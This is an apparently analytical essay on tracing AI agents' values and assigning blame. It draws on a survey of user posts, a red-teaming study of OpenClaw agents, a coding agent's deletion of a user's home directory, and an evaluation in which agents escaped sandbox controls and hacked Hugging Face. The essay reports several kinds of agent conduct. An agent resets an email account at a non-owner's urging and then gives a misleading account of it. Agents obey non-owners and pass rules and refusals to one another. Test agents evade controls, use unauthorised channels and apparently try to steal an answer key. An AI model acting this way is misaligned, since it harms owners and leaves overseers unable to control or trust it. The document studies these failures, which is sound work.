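| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
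| Equitable access | Who can use it at all | 42.8% |

These figures are not success rates for the agents, because the model was told to label a value "not met" even if the writer only worried about it or asked for it. A beginner who wrote that he didn't know where to start would count against equitable access before his agent had done anything.

### Values and settings

Ma and colleagues conclude that values related mostly to the conditions users set for a run (one stretch of delegated work), such as what the agent may spend, what it may access and when it must ask. For example, 54.4% of the posts on affordable operation concerned bills and other resource use, compared with 13.0% of all posts.

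"Mostly" needs qualifying, because the underlying model was still the most common single topic, at 26.4% of all posts, while resource use, access, installation, logs and approvals together made up about 38%. The pattern also comes partly from overlap between the categories. The researchers define affordable operation as the money and resources a run consumes, and one of the 18 parts of the agent as what a run consumes and costs, so a post about an expensive run will nearly always get both labels.

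Their distinction between three kinds of control is more useful for tracing. A gate is a boundary the user sets once, a record lets her check the work afterwards, and a request needs her answer during the run. One user's only rule for outgoing messages was "nothing sends without a human". Others complained that their agents kept asking about steps they had already approved, or showed the question on a machine nobody was watching. The value was met in 67.7% of posts about approvals and other points where a user steps in, but in only 29.4% of posts that reported supervision work as the consequence.

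The office customer's rule about payments above 200 euros produces requests for her approval. The rule takes her little effort if the requests arrive in a chat she already reads. If they appear on an unattended computer, orders get stuck, and she may switch the rule off even though she still wants control over large payments.

A setting is better evidence of a user's wishes than an account given afterwards, because it exists before the run. But the setting may be a default. One OpenClaw user complained that the default configuration let anyone who found the computer's address control the agent. An investigator who found that setting would need to know whether the user had chosen it, or even seen it, before concluding that the user wanted it.

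The cause of a refusal can also be hard to identify. One user was pleased that an agent arranging guest articles "pushed back" on a topic outside the user's expertise. Ma and colleagues attribute this to instructions the user had given in advance. They may be right, but the model's training could have had the same effect, and nobody reran the task without the instructions.

### How much the posts can show

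The study relies entirely on what people chose to post about their agents, and nobody checked what the agents had done. Early adopters with something remarkable to report are probably overrepresented. The researchers also couldn't tell how many people wrote the posts, so the percentages are shares of posts, not of users.

Six people reviewed 400 posts and agreed with the model's choice of value 94.3% of the time. But they saw the model's label before deciding, and the researchers had used the same posts to develop the categories. The model's labels for rare values were less reliable.

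The study also assigned only one value to each post. If the office customer wrote that her agent saves her hours every month, the post would probably count as autonomy met, even if the agent had bought from a firm that mistreats its staff. Most of the 21 values concern what users want from the tool, so they barely cover her concern for other people's working conditions. The study doesn't follow a value from one agent to the next.

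### Agents that researchers tried to break

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email and long-term memory, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat platform Discord. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, and everyone else counted as a non-owner.

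The paper describes eleven main cases. It doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, since one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The first case involves Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and another researcher, Natalie:

1. Natalie asked Ash by email to keep a secret, a made-up password, and Ash agreed within certain limits.
2. Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete her email.
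3. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and came up with resetting the whole email account on its machine.
4. Natalie asked for the reset. Ash first looked for other options, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" solution, and she approved it twice.
5. Ash carried out the reset, lost its access to email and reported that the secret was gone.
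6. Chris found Natalie's email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the email software by hand.

The reset therefore harmed the owner without protecting the secret. The paper later says that Ash deleted Chris's "entire mail server", but its detailed account describes only the loss of the local set-up.

Ash asked for confirmation before the destructive step, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's email. A log containing only the entry "user confirmed twice" would make the reset look properly authorised. A record of an approval therefore has to show who gave it and whether that person had the authority to do so.

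### Was Ash torn between two values?

Shapira and colleagues describe the case as a choice between obeying the owner and keeping another person's secret. They concede that the case is consistent with a conflict of values but does not establish one.

Natalie's persistence could also explain what happened. In another case, agents did most of what non-owners asked, and one handed over a list of 124 emails to someone with no right to see them. One test would be to repeat the request, just as insistently, about an email with no secret in it. If Ash reset the account again, concern for secrecy would be an unlikely explanation.

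The agents' accounts would have misled an investigator. Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that "Nuclear options work", although the email was still in the mailbox. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting Natalie's password "without authorization". The password had not been deleted, and Natalie had asked for it to be deleted. The researchers could correct both accounts because they had the conversation logs and could check the mailbox.

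### Five candidates for the fault

Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be at fault. The case gives a reason to blame each of them, but also a reason to hesitate.

| Candidate | Reason to blame them | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie | She requested the reset and approved it twice | The study had invited her to test the agents |
| Ash | It carried out the reset | Software cannot bear the consequences |
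| Chris | He had not set up access controls | He did not know about the request |
| OpenClaw's developers | Their framework gave Ash unrestricted access to its machine | The paper's description of the set-up lists this access among the project's own choices |
| The model's provider | Its training produced a model that gives in to such pressure | It did not connect the model to Chris's email |

The researchers leave open the question of who is responsible. They argue that the answer depends on whether we ask how people assign blame, how they should assign it, or how courts decide fault. They add that current agents cannot reliably tell whom they serve or who is speaking to them, and that accountability depends on their being able to tell both.

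The first argument shows that there are several questions, but each may still have an answer. On Porter's view that people answer for what they delegate, Chris and the research team would answer first, because they gave Ash its powers and invited others to provoke it. Natalie would answer for her own request. The second argument matters more in practice. If an anonymous stranger had asked for the reset, Chris might never have found out whom to question. But an owner who knows that his agent can't recognise him has even more reason to restrict what it can do.

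### Values from the provider and from other agents

*Agents of Chaos* uses "values" to mean the constraints and tendencies that the owner and the provider build into an agent. In one case, the provider seems to have imposed such a constraint without telling anyone. When asked about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Quinn, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, found the relevant news, but its answer broke off with "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened with questions about research on censorship in language models.

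Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the provider, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The topics involved support this, but the error message doesn't include a reason. Since anyone can download Kimi K2.5, researchers could run it on another company's servers and ask it the same questions. If the answers were complete, the interruption would come from Moonshot's service and not from the model's training.

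Agents also picked up rules from one another. Natalie asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests from Natalie. Mira also asked the agents' owner, Andy, for guidance, but its new rule came from Doug. Anyone who later saw Mira refuse a request might assume that Andy had set the rule.

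The result was arguably good for Andy, but the same route can spread rules that no owner would accept. In another case, a non-owner got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the non-owner could edit. The agent passed the link to a second agent without being asked. To trace such a rule, an investigator would need both the link and the version of the document that the agent read.

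### The deleted home directory

On 10 July 2026, a request to clean up one folder led to the deletion of most of the investor Matt Shumer's files. He was using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had just released the model, which has an "ultra" mode that can delegate work to other models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, an entry based on four press reports, links to an article that quotes Shumer's post: "GPT-5.6-Sol just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files."

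No single source tells the whole story, but together they give these steps:

1. Shumer ran Codex in full-access mode, which lets it work directly on the computer. He acknowledged this himself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.
2. He asked it to clean up one project directory, as Xu and colleagues describe the request.
3. A sub-agent reviewed part of the work.
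4. The sub-agent got the location of a directory wrong and ran a command that permanently deletes files. The command was aimed at Shumer's home directory, which holds all of a user's personal files.
5. Shumer stopped it, but by then most of the files were gone.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained what OpenAI found when it investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions. They happened most commonly when Codex had full access and ran without automatic review or a sandbox, which would have confined it to certain files. The model tried to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

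This explanation covers a group of reports, though it fits Shumer's case well. Second-hand versions are less exact. For example, Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes "most commonly" to "almost always" and reports that the model cleared the setting itself, which would not have deleted any files.

### Did the limit get lost?

Xu and colleagues present the deletion as a real example of the failure their benchmark tests for, in which a user's limit is lost when work is delegated. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't establish this. The sub-agent may have known that it should touch only one project and mistaken the home directory for a temporary one. Or the main agent may have passed on a vague order to clean up. An investigator could tell which happened only from the message that the sub-agent received.

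A more careful handoff would help if the limit got lost, but it would not prevent a mistake in a command. Confining the sub-agent to the project directory would have protected the other files in both cases.

There is also no sign that the deletion served a value held by Shumer or OpenAI, though training may have contributed. According to eWeek, OpenAI warned in the system card for GPT-5.6, its safety report on the model, that the model could be overly persistent and assume that actions are permitted unless explicitly prohibited. Shumer never chose that norm. eWeek also reports that OpenAI had found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone. But if the sub-agent merely confused two directories, the model's tendency to assume permission had little to do with the deletion.

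It is easier to say who should answer for the loss. Xu and colleagues stress that Shumer's request never authorised access to all his files, although he had switched on the mode that made such access possible. He took a risk by running the agent without protection, but he did not thereby permit it to delete his files. OpenAI seems to agree, since it said that such deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode and promised more safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. A news briefing, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), reports that OpenAI had patched the flaw by 20 August.

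Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake" by the model. Honesty can reduce a person's blame, but when software fails, it matters more whether the developer could have foreseen the failure. The system card suggests that OpenAI had foreseen a similar one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills under reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was the main driver.

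People had asked the agents to complete evaluation tasks. OpenAI describes the agents' attack on a private company as misaligned with the goals of those tasks, so nobody's instructions directly explain it. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the agents attacked to steal the answer key.

That is only one possible motive. The agents may instead have wanted to find out how the evaluation graded their work.

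Either motive would connect the attack to the evaluation rather than to anything the agents wanted from Hugging Face for its own sake, but would not explain why the agents cared about their results. Training that rewards models for passing automated tests is a plausible source of that concern, but confirming this would require comparing models trained in different ways. OpenAI also reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, so some agents may have adopted the aim from others. An investigator would have to check whether each agent pursued the aim before reading about it.

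The investigation also depended on who held the records. Hugging Face could study the intrusion in its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning. According to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, the agents began hacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI supposedly did not realise what had happened until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. At the end of the month, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted how much the two companies had published. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's full report and two independent ones followed on 26 August, but some information was still missing.

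OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on OpenAI's released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a situation that did not occur. Even if it is correct, OpenAI chose to run the test without those guardrails. OpenAI built the models, set the tasks and operated the systems, so it is the obvious party to answer to Hugging Face, even though it is still uncertain where the agents' aim came from.

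### Finding where a value came from

Of these sources, only the posts contain many users' own statements of what matters to them. These statements are good evidence that someone holds a value, but much weaker evidence that an agent acted on it. For example, if a user wants privacy and reports that nothing leaked, the agent may respect privacy, or it may never have had a reason to share anything.

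In a staged deployment, researchers know who owns each agent and can log every message. This let them trace the email reset to Natalie rather than Chris. But they ran no comparison without the secret, so they could not tell whether secrecy or Natalie's persistence had led Ash to act. They could still run that comparison, which researchers surveying old posts cannot do.

Incident investigators deal with real losses and sometimes get detailed records, which might show, for example, whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answer key. But each incident happens only once, and the company that holds the records may itself be under suspicion. As with conventions among agents, reruns could show only how often such an incident happens.

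All three sources tend to miss failures that nobody notices. When an agent deletes a home directory, its user finds out within minutes. But if the office customer's agent spends 150 euros at a firm that mistreats its workers, the paper still arrives on time, so she sees no reason to complain and might even write a post praising the agent.

Researchers would have to search for such cases deliberately. Ma and colleagues suggest following the same users over several runs with interviews or diaries. If such a study also recorded the users' values beforehand and stored every handoff between agents, researchers could rerun a random sample of the purchases without the preference for good labour conditions.
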